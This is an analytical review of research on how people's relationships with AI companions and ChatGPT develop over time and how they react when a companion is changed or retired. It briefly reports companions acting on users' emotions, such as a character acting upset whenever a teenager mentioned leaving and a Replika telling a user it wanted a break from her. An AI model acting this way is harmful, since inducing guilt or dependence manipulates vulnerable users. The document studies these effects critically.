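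This survey and the year-long study appear to share participants, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent findings. Both recruited through Prolific with the same eligibility rules and paid $4, and their dates overlap. Their participants were also nearly identical in gender (48.5% and 48.1% men) and relationship status (40.3% and 40.6% single). The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), gives an average of 5.01 for how sorry participants would be if chatbots disappeared, compared with 4.97 in the first survey of the year-long study. The researchers don't state that the samples overlap, but these figures are what one would expect if they had added 51 people to the original 1,131.

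The two studies' results conflict on one point. In the single survey, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being overall. In the year-long study, people who used them more intensively at the second survey had lower well-being, after the researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start. That adjustment may explain the difference. Another possibility is that some people agreed with every statement in the first survey, which would have given them high scores on both intensity and well-being, and that most of them may no longer have been in the sample a year later.

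### A tool in surveys, a companion in conversation

Many Character.AI users saw the characters as companions, which isn't surprising because they had chosen an app full of them. Luther and Sarigül, in *From Tools to Companions*, studied perceptions of AI agents more broadly, with 1,007 participants and six surveys within a year. Participants increasingly saw AI as a tool instead of a social actor, the opposite of what Luther and Sarigül expected. People who were lonelier at the start were no more likely to shift in either direction. Intentions to use AI began high and declined, apart from a small upturn.

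This result fits the idea that people anthropomorphise a chatbot less as they learn to predict it. But people felt equally close to AI however they classified it, so the shift is weak evidence that they were becoming less attached.

Chat records suggest a different trend. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contained about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026, and the average participant had been active for nearly two years. Another language model labelled the conversations. Over time, more participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, and their companion conversations got longer. Participants also disclosed more kinds of personal information, and did so more often.

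These findings may be compatible, since what people call a chatbot can differ from how they talk to it. The participants also differed. Karnam and colleagues included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon stopped, so a trend among the remaining users can't show how a typical new user will change.

ChatGPT also changed over those three years. By Karnam and colleagues' measure, the chatbot's tendency to present itself as human-like doubled. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and the practice became more prominent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. People may have become more personal because they had used ChatGPT for longer, or because newer versions encouraged it. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing new and experienced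 users of the same version. If new users in 2025 were as personal as people who had joined in 2022, the change in the chatbot would be the more likely cause.

### What logs show that surveys can't

OpenAI can observe far more people than any outside researcher. Its 2025 analysis of ChatGPT usage, as quoted by The Independent, found "user cohorts increasing their activity over time" (a cohort is a group of people who started at about the same time). OpenAI attributes this to better models and to people discovering new uses. But more activity doesn't necessarily mean more attachment. Zhao and colleagues report that research covering 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

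Averages like this can miss a small group of people who use ChatGPT very differently. Besides its trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports an analysis of more than 3 million ordinary conversations from 2024. So that no person had to read the conversations, OpenAI's researchers used a language model to check them for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most of these users rarely or never showed any given sign, but for a small number the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations.

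The researchers also used the logs to track how individuals changed. For each sign, they fitted a line to the share of a person's daily conversations that contained it. Most people's lines were flat or falling, but a minority's rose. A survey of a few hundred people might include hardly any of that minority. The falling lines are harder to interpret because people entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, which may have been an unusually emotional time for some of them.

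Usage logs don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In the single survey of Character.AI users, only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of the 237 people who donated chat histories had at least one conversation the researchers classified as companionship. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one conversation doesn't make companionship someone's main reason, and romantic role-play can be closer to writing fiction than to having a relationship. The donors also chose which conversations to share. Still, the survey question alone would have missed a lot of companionship use.

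Logs don't directly measure how people feel. OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell whether a rise in emotional conversations came from the chatbot or from something in the person's life. They could match logs to survey answers for only about 400 people. Of these, those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations, which is some evidence that people's answers to such questions are meaningful.

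Logs can also show who starts a conversation. *RealCompanion* (2026) presents the transcripts of ten people using an AI companion. The companion sent the first message on 217 of the 430 days in the records. A survey that asked these people how often they talked to their companion would not distinguish those days from the days when the user wrote first.

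## What long-term users say in interviews

Chat records can show that someone has started writing to a chatbot every night, but researchers have to interview users to learn how the habit began and what they think the chatbot is. Many long-term users describe growing close to a chatbot over months, which is nearly the opposite of what happened when researchers assigned people to chat with Mitsuku. Part of the difference is that interviews with long-term users leave out people who quit early.

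### New Replika users over twelve weeks

Skjuve and colleagues' 2021 interviews with 18 Replika users suggested that curiosity about the chatbot can grow into a stable bond. For a study published in 2022, the team followed 25 people who had recently started using Replika, interviewing them over 12 weeks. These people had chosen the app themselves, but neither they nor the researchers knew at the start whether they would become attached to it.

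Relationships formed gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts, and self-disclosure was central to them. But some people confided in Replika much earlier than others, and their relationships then developed differently too. One user might tell it about her mother's illness on the second day, while another might wait until the tenth week. Averaging many such users would show a slow, steady rise in self-disclosure that few of them had experienced.

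People grew closer to Replika partly because they could do many different things with it and partly because it met needs for social contact and self-reflection. Unpredictable behaviour and technical faults set relationships back and could end them. *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development*, the Oslo thesis that includes both sets of interviews, treats these as the rewards and costs that, according to social penetration theory, people weigh in relationships. This interpretation fits the interviews, but it would fit almost any findings, because almost any reason for staying can count as a reward and almost any reason for leaving can count as a cost.

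The 2021 interview study reported that users began emotional exploration quickly, whereas the 25 newer users reached that stage gradually. People who open up quickly may be more likely to keep using Replika, and therefore to be included in a study of established users. Established users may also remember the conversation that started the friendship but forget the weeks of small talk before it.

*A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023) followed 28 new Replika users, who answered a questionnaire every two weeks for 12 weeks. They talked with Replika about many topics, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. The depth of their conversations developed in at least four ways. Some users also found it personal or intimate to talk about their daily activities, or to play and make up stories with Replika.

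This last finding weakens one piece of evidence against social penetration theory. In the two-week Replika study by Christoforakos and colleagues, participants came to feel closer to Replika even though they rated their conversations as not far from small talk. If telling Replika about an ordinary day can feel intimate, a scale with small talk at the bottom would understate that intimacy.

### From errands to confidences

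People who confide in a general-purpose assistant often say they never planned to. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied people who already used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept a diary of these conversations for two weeks and then gave an interview. Of the 32 who started, 24 finished, and most of those 24 were young and lived in the UK. The table shows how many of them described each part of the process of coming to trust a chatbot.

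| What people described | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Doubting at first that a chatbot could help, or feeling that AI was unavoidable | 12 |
| Drifting into emotional support from other uses | 9 |
| Checking whether its information was right | 11 |
| Learning to shape its answers | 17 |
| Coming to see it as partly like a human and partly like a machine | 22 |
| Feeling in control of the conversation | 21 |
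| Using it out of habit and feeling close to it | 11 |

Volpato and colleagues arrange these as phases, from early doubts to habit and closeness. But the counts don't show that any participant went through all of them. Fewer than half described the last phase, even though all of them used a chatbot for support every week. Someone who didn't mention a phase may still have gone through it. The diaries were also too short to capture the whole process, so the accounts of the early phases rely on participants' memories.

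One participant, whom the researchers call Leigh, had used a chatbot for emotional support for about six months and said that starting a conversation now "kind of happens automatically". Leigh gave little thought to the subject of these conversations and described them as an "emotional dump", which sounds more like a routine than a growing attachment.

The diaries did capture one change as it happened. The chatbot's replies made a participant called Xiam feel "unseen", so Xiam rewrote its standing instructions and felt more seen in the next entry. Ratings can also rise with use, then, because people who keep a chatbot can adjust it until it suits them. Participants in a trial with a fixed chatbot have much less chance to do that.

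Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe similar changes in the chatbot's role in *Digital Companionship*, the latest version of their study of heavy Replika and ChatGPT users. Of the 15 ChatGPT users they interviewed, 13 used it mainly to get things done, but about a third also found emotional support in it, often after an upheaval. One man started by asking medical questions about his son's chronic condition and ended up confiding in ChatGPT about how he was coping.

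Roles could also change in the other direction. About half of the 15 Replika users gave their companion practical work, such as helping them write or practise a language. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and asked the mentor for advice about her relationship with the friend. If a questionnaire makes people choose between "tool" and "friend", someone who has started to see their chatbot as both could appear to have switched from one to the other.

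Some users' relationships with chatbots become romantic. INGENIO, a research institute in Valencia, reports on interviews with 17 people in romantic relationships with ChatGPT or characters on platforms such as Replika and Character.AI. Some had held symbolic weddings. One was trying to have a simulated baby with an AI partner and had marked the relevant dates in a calendar. Another had gone to ChatGPT with a legal problem and said it then began "sharing more emotional things".

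By that account, ChatGPT became more intimate first and the user followed. If so, the cause was the kind of relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues varied in their trial. But chatbots also adopt the tone of the person writing to them, so the user may have become more intimate first without noticing. The chat transcript would be better evidence of who changed first than the user's recollection.

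### Good and bad ways to be remembered

In randomised trials, giving a chatbot a memory made little difference to how much people liked it. Interviews suggest this may be because users welcome some of what a companion recalls and resent the rest. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and characters, and asked eight of them specifically about memory. Most of the eight used Chinese apps such as Xingye and Doubao, and several had used AI characters for years.

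Two users preferred a companion to use what it remembered rather than announce that it remembered something. One praised a companion for asking whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet. The other liked it when a character in a role-play silently put the user's hand in his own pocket, as he had done before.

The memories that users didn't want companions to bring up were often as accurate as the ones they welcomed. One user was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink to cool down and got a reminder not to have anything cold. Companions also brought up a cold that had cleared up weeks ago, or treated someone as introverted in every situation because of a few earlier remarks. One user had this kind of problem every three or four days.

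If welcome and unwelcome reminders are both common, their effects could cancel out, and a trial would find no average effect of memory on liking even if memory mattered a good deal to most participants. This is speculative, since eight interviews can't show how common either kind is. Memory also may not become more valuable over the years, because a chatbot that someone has used for longer has also stored more outdated facts about them.

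Users also react differently to the chatbot's forgetting. In Lopez Torres's interviews for *Before and After Lockdown* (2023), one user compared talking to Replika when it forgot things to talking to a mother with late-stage Alzheimer's, and had learned to expect less of the chatbot. A few others found the forgetting useful because they could tell Replika something embarrassing without any awkwardness later.

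Some users erase or back up their chatbot's memories, which they couldn't do with a friend. One woman in the study by Manoli and colleagues asked her Replika whether it should recommend that she delete the app. It replied that it wanted a break from her for a week or two. Heartbroken, she begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. Another woman backed up her Replika's chats every month because she felt that, as the partner with a body, she owed it that.

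### Putting up with a faulty companion

Lopez Torres interviewed 20 Replika users twice, in rounds that began in March 2022 and May 2023. The users had volunteered through Reddit. By the first interview, they had used the app regularly for at least three months, and for nine months on average. Almost all had received replies that seemed scripted or unrelated to the conversation.

Some users worked around Replika's faults by looking up synonyms for words that triggered stock replies, or by giving it several answers to choose from. Many ignored a bad reply during casual chat but found it much more disruptive when they were upset and wanted comfort. According to attachment theory, those are the conversations that matter most, so a few faults at those times could do more damage than a larger number during casual chat.

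By the second interview, four of the 20 had ended the relationship. The other 16 all talked to Replika less than before. Half of them said the relationship mattered less to them. The other half said it mattered just as much even though they talked less, a pattern the 2021 interviews had suggested.

Some people talked to Replika less because they had started going out and dating again after the pandemic, and others because the novelty had worn off. Those who stopped using it mostly blamed its technical limits and changes to the app. Its developer altered the app substantially in early 2023, between the two interviews, so the study can't show how these relationships would have changed if the app had stayed the same.

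Users didn't always prefer a better language model. Some had looked forward to more advanced chatbots, but found ChatGPT too matter-of-fact when they tried it. One preferred Replika's "goofy" remarks to replies that were always rational. People may come to like oddities that would put off a new user, especially if they associate them with a particular companion.

### Real during the conversation, doubted afterwards

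Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for deep attachment to a chatbot combined with reluctance to accept it as a real person. One man considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, but was "not ready" to believe it had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted the chatbot was alive, but would have hesitated to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

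About half of the Replika users interviewed thought that its human-like qualities were genuine, so the paper's abstract goes too far in describing users as denying that chatbots have "real" human qualities. In the accompanying survey of 202 users, 27.7% of Replika users believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. People who are attached to a chatbot therefore differ in whether they think it may have feelings.

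Most people who held both views said that the conversations felt real at the time, but that this seemed impossible once they thought about it. Syrl, whom Volpato and colleagues interviewed, described a chatbot as perhaps a "best friend" but said in the same interview that it didn't understand what Syrl was trying to say.

This may be why Kirk and colleagues found only a weak link between thinking that AI seems conscious and believing that it is. It also makes studies harder to compare. Someone who has just finished a warm conversation may answer based on how it felt, while someone asked about machine consciousness in an interview has been invited to reflect. The same person could give different answers on the same day without a lasting change in how they see the chatbot.

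People can feel responsible for a chatbot even when they believe it isn't real. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged relevant to teenagers, most of them about companion chatbots. One poster felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Another described a character that acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. If a companion is designed to respond like that, telling users that it's a program may not relieve their guilt.

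### Who gets interviewed

Most of these researchers recruited people who had kept using their chatbot, and anyone who found it dull had probably left long before. Lopez Torres and Manoli's team accepted only established users, and everyone in the INGENIO study was in a romance with an AI. All 15 Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed reported mental health benefits, but people who felt worse would have had good reason to quit.

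Embarrassment could also keep some users out of interview studies. One Replika user said that family and friends would think he was crazy if they knew about the relationship. He agreed to an interview anyway, but people who are more ashamed may not. Volpato and colleagues accepted only people who were comfortable discussing their personal experiences, and excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health.

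Studies of online posts can be biased the other way. In the study of teenagers, researchers searched Reddit for signs of overreliance, and their scoring favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery. As one would expect from that search, they found many accounts of lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and guilt. They also inferred the writers' ages from the text. How researchers found each group could explain much of the contrast between the interviews, where companions seem to help adults, and these posts, where they seem to harm teenagers.

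Laestadius (2022) noted in *Too human and not human enough* that earlier research on Replika, including the 2021 interviews, had found largely positive outcomes. But in their own reports, some users said they kept up the relationship even though it was harming their mental health. Neither kind of study can show which experience is more common.

Interviews are better than one-time surveys at showing the order of events. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, surveyed 612 people in China once and found that those who used companion apps more often were more attached to them (0.44 on a scale where 0 means no link). Frequent use might lead to attachment or result from it. The researchers had also interviewed ten people with at least six months' experience, who could have said which came first for them, but used those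 interviews only to improve the questionnaire.

If someone feels better after starting to use a chatbot, that doesn't establish that the chatbot was the cause. A woman going through a divorce told Manoli and colleagues that Replika had an immediate and powerful effect on her mental health. Her account is good evidence that a person can experience Replika as a turning point, but much weaker evidence that she would have been worse off without it, because she might have started to recover that month anyway.

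### Why Mitsuku's users felt differently

The Mitsuku study included people who would have abandoned the chatbot after one conversation, while most of the interview studies did not. This difference in participants could by itself make one chatbot seem to lose its appeal over time and another seem to gain it.

It can't explain everything, because relationships with Replika also formed among the 25 new users whom Skjuve and colleagues followed. But those users had sought out a companion, while Mitsuku's users were chatting with it as part of a study. Replika also let people do more than chat.

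Mitsuku's users complained of repetition, forgetting and replies that made no sense. Long-term Replika users have much the same complaints but are more willing to put up with the problems. Someone who relies on Replika after a divorce may search a thesaurus for words that won't trigger a stock reply, while a student told to chat with Mitsuku every three days has little reason to go to that trouble.

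Averages may also exaggerate the clash. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?*, a Dutch student thesis, gave 11 people a WhatsApp chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo and followed them for two months. Their experiences varied enormously, even though they all used the same chatbot. Similarly, a few people could have warmed to Mitsuku while its average ratings fell, and interviewers looking for chatbot friendships would have found those few.

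Researchers could reduce the problem by interviewing people regardless of what they come to think of the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* did this with people assigned to Replika, interviewing them on the first and last days of the 21-day study. To study people who choose a companion themselves, researchers could recruit them on the day they download it and interview both those who delete it within a week and those who keep using it.

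## What happens when a companion changes or is taken away

A bond with a chatbot may not become apparent until the chatbot changes or is taken away. Ruth could give her conversations middling ratings for months, call the chatbot a tool, and learn how much it mattered to her only when its replies stopped sounding familiar. Attachment theory predicts this, and in the four-week trial of friendlier and colder chatbots, sadness about parting rose mainly in the last week, when the conversations were about to end. A one-session experiment can't detect such a bond, because someone who has talked to a chatbot only once would lose little if it changed. But companies alter and withdraw chatbots that people have used for years, and researchers can study what those people write afterwards.

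### Replika in February 2023

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's developer then removed erotic role play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". Some people who had never paid for the feature also said their companion's personality had changed.

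De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023. Software classed each post as positive, negative or neutral. Before the February change, people wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, they wrote 60 positive and 141 negative ones. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change, but fell slightly over the same weeks of 2022 and after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise.

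People complain about any product that gets worse, so a negative post isn't necessarily a sign of grief. Two of the researchers therefore read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. They judged that 60 connected the sadness to changes in Replika and 40 described losing a Replika altogether. Sad posts made up about 12% of all posts after the change. If those 100 are typical, roughly one post in 20 (0.12 × 0.40) expressed sadness at a lost companion. Other people may have grieved in posts that the software classed as angry or fearful.

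Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so the people posting in February probably included many who hadn't been posting in January. The figures show that posts on the forums became unhappier overall, but they don't quite show that individual users did.

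*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a later analysis by De Freitas's team, covers 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Boles considers the larger jump consistent with Replika's focus on intimate relationships. But the daily averages in the earlier paper imply that about 25% of Replika posts were already negative before the change. The rise would then be 13 points, the same as ChatGPT's. Both communities fairly clearly became more negative, but it is less clear that Replika's users reacted more strongly.

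### Mourning and disappointment

De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate grief from ordinary disappointment by asking 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. Participants rated how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn, which included feeling that life had less meaning. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika (74.9 out of 100) as by losing their favourite app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than any of the other products, including a favourite brand (46.6), and the only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet (74.8).

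How much people used something also predicted how much they would mourn it. Hours of use accounted for about 17% of the variation in mourning, while the type of thing accounted for about 6%. This fits the idea that a bond grows with use, though people also spend more time with things they already care about.

These users were probably not typical, because Replika's chief executive helped the researchers post the survey in the app's official communities. In a separate survey of 101 users from Reddit, people felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests that many had few close ties to begin with.

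### Is it still the same companion?

De Freitas and colleagues think people mourn after an update because they believe the original companion is gone, even though a companion with the same name and face is still on their phone. They call this "identity discontinuity" and tested it by asking users of companion apps to imagine updates.

In the first experiment, with 320 people, those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their expected mourning at 50.6 out of 100, compared with 8.5 for those who imagined no change. Offering a way back to the old version lowered the rating to 39.0 in the group that imagined a cold companion, but raised it to 16.2 in the group that imagined no change. The researchers suggest that the offer may have made the second group suspect a hidden difference.

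A second experiment, with 302 people, tested updates that made the companion more capable.

| Imagined update | Sense that the companion had changed identity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Understands language and emotion better | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Talks to 8,000 other users and loves 600 of them | 57.2 | 40.0 |

People agreed that both updates were technical improvements, but they mourned more after either update than when nothing changed. A company could therefore distress its users by releasing an update that scores better on all of the company's tests.

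The table fits the proposed explanation less well. Better language skills made the companion seem much less like itself but added only 7.5 points of mourning. The companion's love for 600 other people added a further 18.6 points, although the sense of changed identity rose by only 11.5. Something else seems to matter, perhaps jealousy or the feeling of no longer being special. People also rated identity and mourning on the same page, so the data can't show that one led to the other. And they were predicting their feelings about an imaginary update, so they may feel differently about a real one.

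### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days, after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, the protests could show whether people also grieve for a chatbot that wasn't marketed as a companion.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, a period covering GPT-4o's first removal and the reversal. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. One person called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business", and another wrote, "I lost Solace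 today", apparently using the companion's name.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until the end of March 2026, after the final retirement, and used GPT-4o mini to code 61,846 posts. People's reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o included that they valued a relationship formed over long use, but also that they thought its replacement was inadequate or OpenAI's decision was unreasonable.

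Posts with a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o can't show how common grief was, because people who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts were also public appeals to a company, so people may have worded them as strongly as they could. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared 150 posts from two days in August 2025 and found mostly loss in the Japanese posts and more anger and criticism in the English ones. A hashtag also doesn't record how long someone has used a model, so this evidence can't show whether losing it is worse after a year of conversations than after a month.

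According to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), people whose ChatGPT companions changed after updates tried to preserve them by instructing the model how to behave or by moving the companion to another platform. Lai describes Jaime Banks's research on the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app, in which users' responses depended on what they believed their companion was. Those who thought its persona could move tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved as if it had died.

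Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies about depending on companion chatbots and about having them changed or taken away. They found many reports of distress, low mood and isolation after a change, but these came largely from users' own accounts rather than clinical assessments. The reviewers also searched for terms such as "grief", "loss" and "distress", so they could easily have missed a study of users who took an update calmly.

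### Two weeks without AI

An update usually reaches everyone at once, so researchers have no comparable group still using the old version. Zhao and colleagues created a comparison by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants earned $80 for completing the 14 days and $5.71 for completing the one day.

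Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that would be 0.2 points. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). Their time spent socialising rose more on average. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

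More people completed the final survey in the 14-day group (86%) than in the one-day group (74%), perhaps because they were waiting for a larger bonus. Correcting for this difference in completion gave similar results. A harder problem is that everyone knew what they had given up. Someone who expects a break from technology to be good for them may phone a friend more readily, or may simply report feeling less lonely.

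This trial shows little about companionship. 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who gave up Replika might also turn to other people more but would lose a source of comfort, so their loneliness could rise or fall. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found accounts of people returning to human relationships after losing a companion, as well as accounts of grief that didn't resolve.

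The recruitment also left out the people who would have found the loss hardest. Participants had all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who found the idea unbearable could refuse. The break had no significant effect on their emotional state, as one would expect of people who were giving up a useful tool and knew they would soon get it back.

Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older, while hours of daily use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't randomise when people opened their accounts, and those who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

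### Is it attachment?

The 2026 review in Addictive Behaviors Reports that Dolan covered found no demonstration of true attachment or behavioural addiction. Studies of people who lost a companion chatbot provide some evidence of true attachment, but they don't demonstrate it.

Attachment researchers usually look for four signs: trying to stay close to the other party, turning to them for comfort when upset, exploring the world more confidently because of them, and becoming distressed at separation. The studies of loss show plenty of distress, at least among people who post about it. Attempts to rebuild a companion on another platform look like efforts to stay close. But posts written after an update are a poor record of whether people had used the companion for comfort, and they contain almost no evidence of whether it made them more confident elsewhere.

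Distress at separation is also the least distinctive of the four. Replika users expected to mourn even a favourite brand to some extent, though nobody thinks a brand is an attachment figure. Replika scored higher on the same scale, which suggests a difference of degree.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way, so a chatbot's inability to care about its user doesn't rule out attachment. According to a summary from Harvard, De Freitas considers AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because, unlike celebrities or inanimate objects, they respond to people personally and are always available. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) ask instead whether people and chatbots have close relationships, and find some of the usual features, such as mutual influence and frequent, varied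 conversation.

Whether a person is attached to a chatbot is a separate question from whether the two have a relationship, which depends on both of them. Attachment theory describes an infant's bond by what the infant does, regardless of what the parent feels, so a person could in principle be attached to something that feels nothing. The review's conclusion still seems right as a description of the evidence, since nobody has shown all four features in the same users, but it doesn't show that attachment to a chatbot is impossible.

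### Is it addiction?

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article about the discontinuation of AI mental health services, lists the features that compulsive AI use might share with other addictions: preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. Studies of companion loss are mainly relevant to withdrawal. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the reactions to Replika's 2023 change as "withdrawal-like", but says they may not be clinically diagnosable.

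That comparison is weakened by the fact that Replika's users could still talk to Replika all day, and most people who lost GPT-4o still had GPT-5. If they had been craving chatbot conversation in general, the replacement should have helped. Many complained instead that it was the wrong companion, which sounds more like grief. Replika's users did lose access to erotic role play, however, so some of their distress may have been a craving for that.

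The trial by Zhao and colleagues offers a little evidence about people's control over their AI use. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had stayed off AI throughout. Two weeks later, they reported spending less time on it than the one-day group did, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. There was no sign of a rebound, but these were people who had been willing to stop.

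Other people do report the remaining symptoms. Neuroscience News describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. Some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or had problems with work, studies or relationships. Because the researchers chose posts on this subject, the analysis can't show how common such cases are. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" because there is too little evidence that users suffer harm or impairment.

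*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a study that defines addiction to generative AI as a state of excessive attachment. Under that definition, evidence of a strong bond counts towards a diagnosis of addiction even if nobody has asked whether the bond harms the person.

### Whether the name matters

One reply to this dispute is that a person who can't sleep because her companion has vanished is suffering, whatever psychologists call it. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects* takes roughly this position, suggesting that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a support service and that the loss may also be a consumer protection issue. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", but he worries that it leaves people open to harm from a company's decisions.

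This is a good reason not to wait for an agreed definition before asking companies to give notice of changes. But whether the user's reaction is addiction or grief does affect what else would help. If she is addicted, losing the chatbot might start her recovery, and restoring it might set her back. If she is grieving, the loss itself is the harm, and restoring the companion could relieve it.

Even then, restoring the old version has limits. Replika's developer offered it back after seven weeks, and only to people who had joined before February 2023. Among people who imagined an update, those who could go back to the old version mourned only about a quarter less, and they still rated their sense that the companion had become someone else at 70 out of 100.
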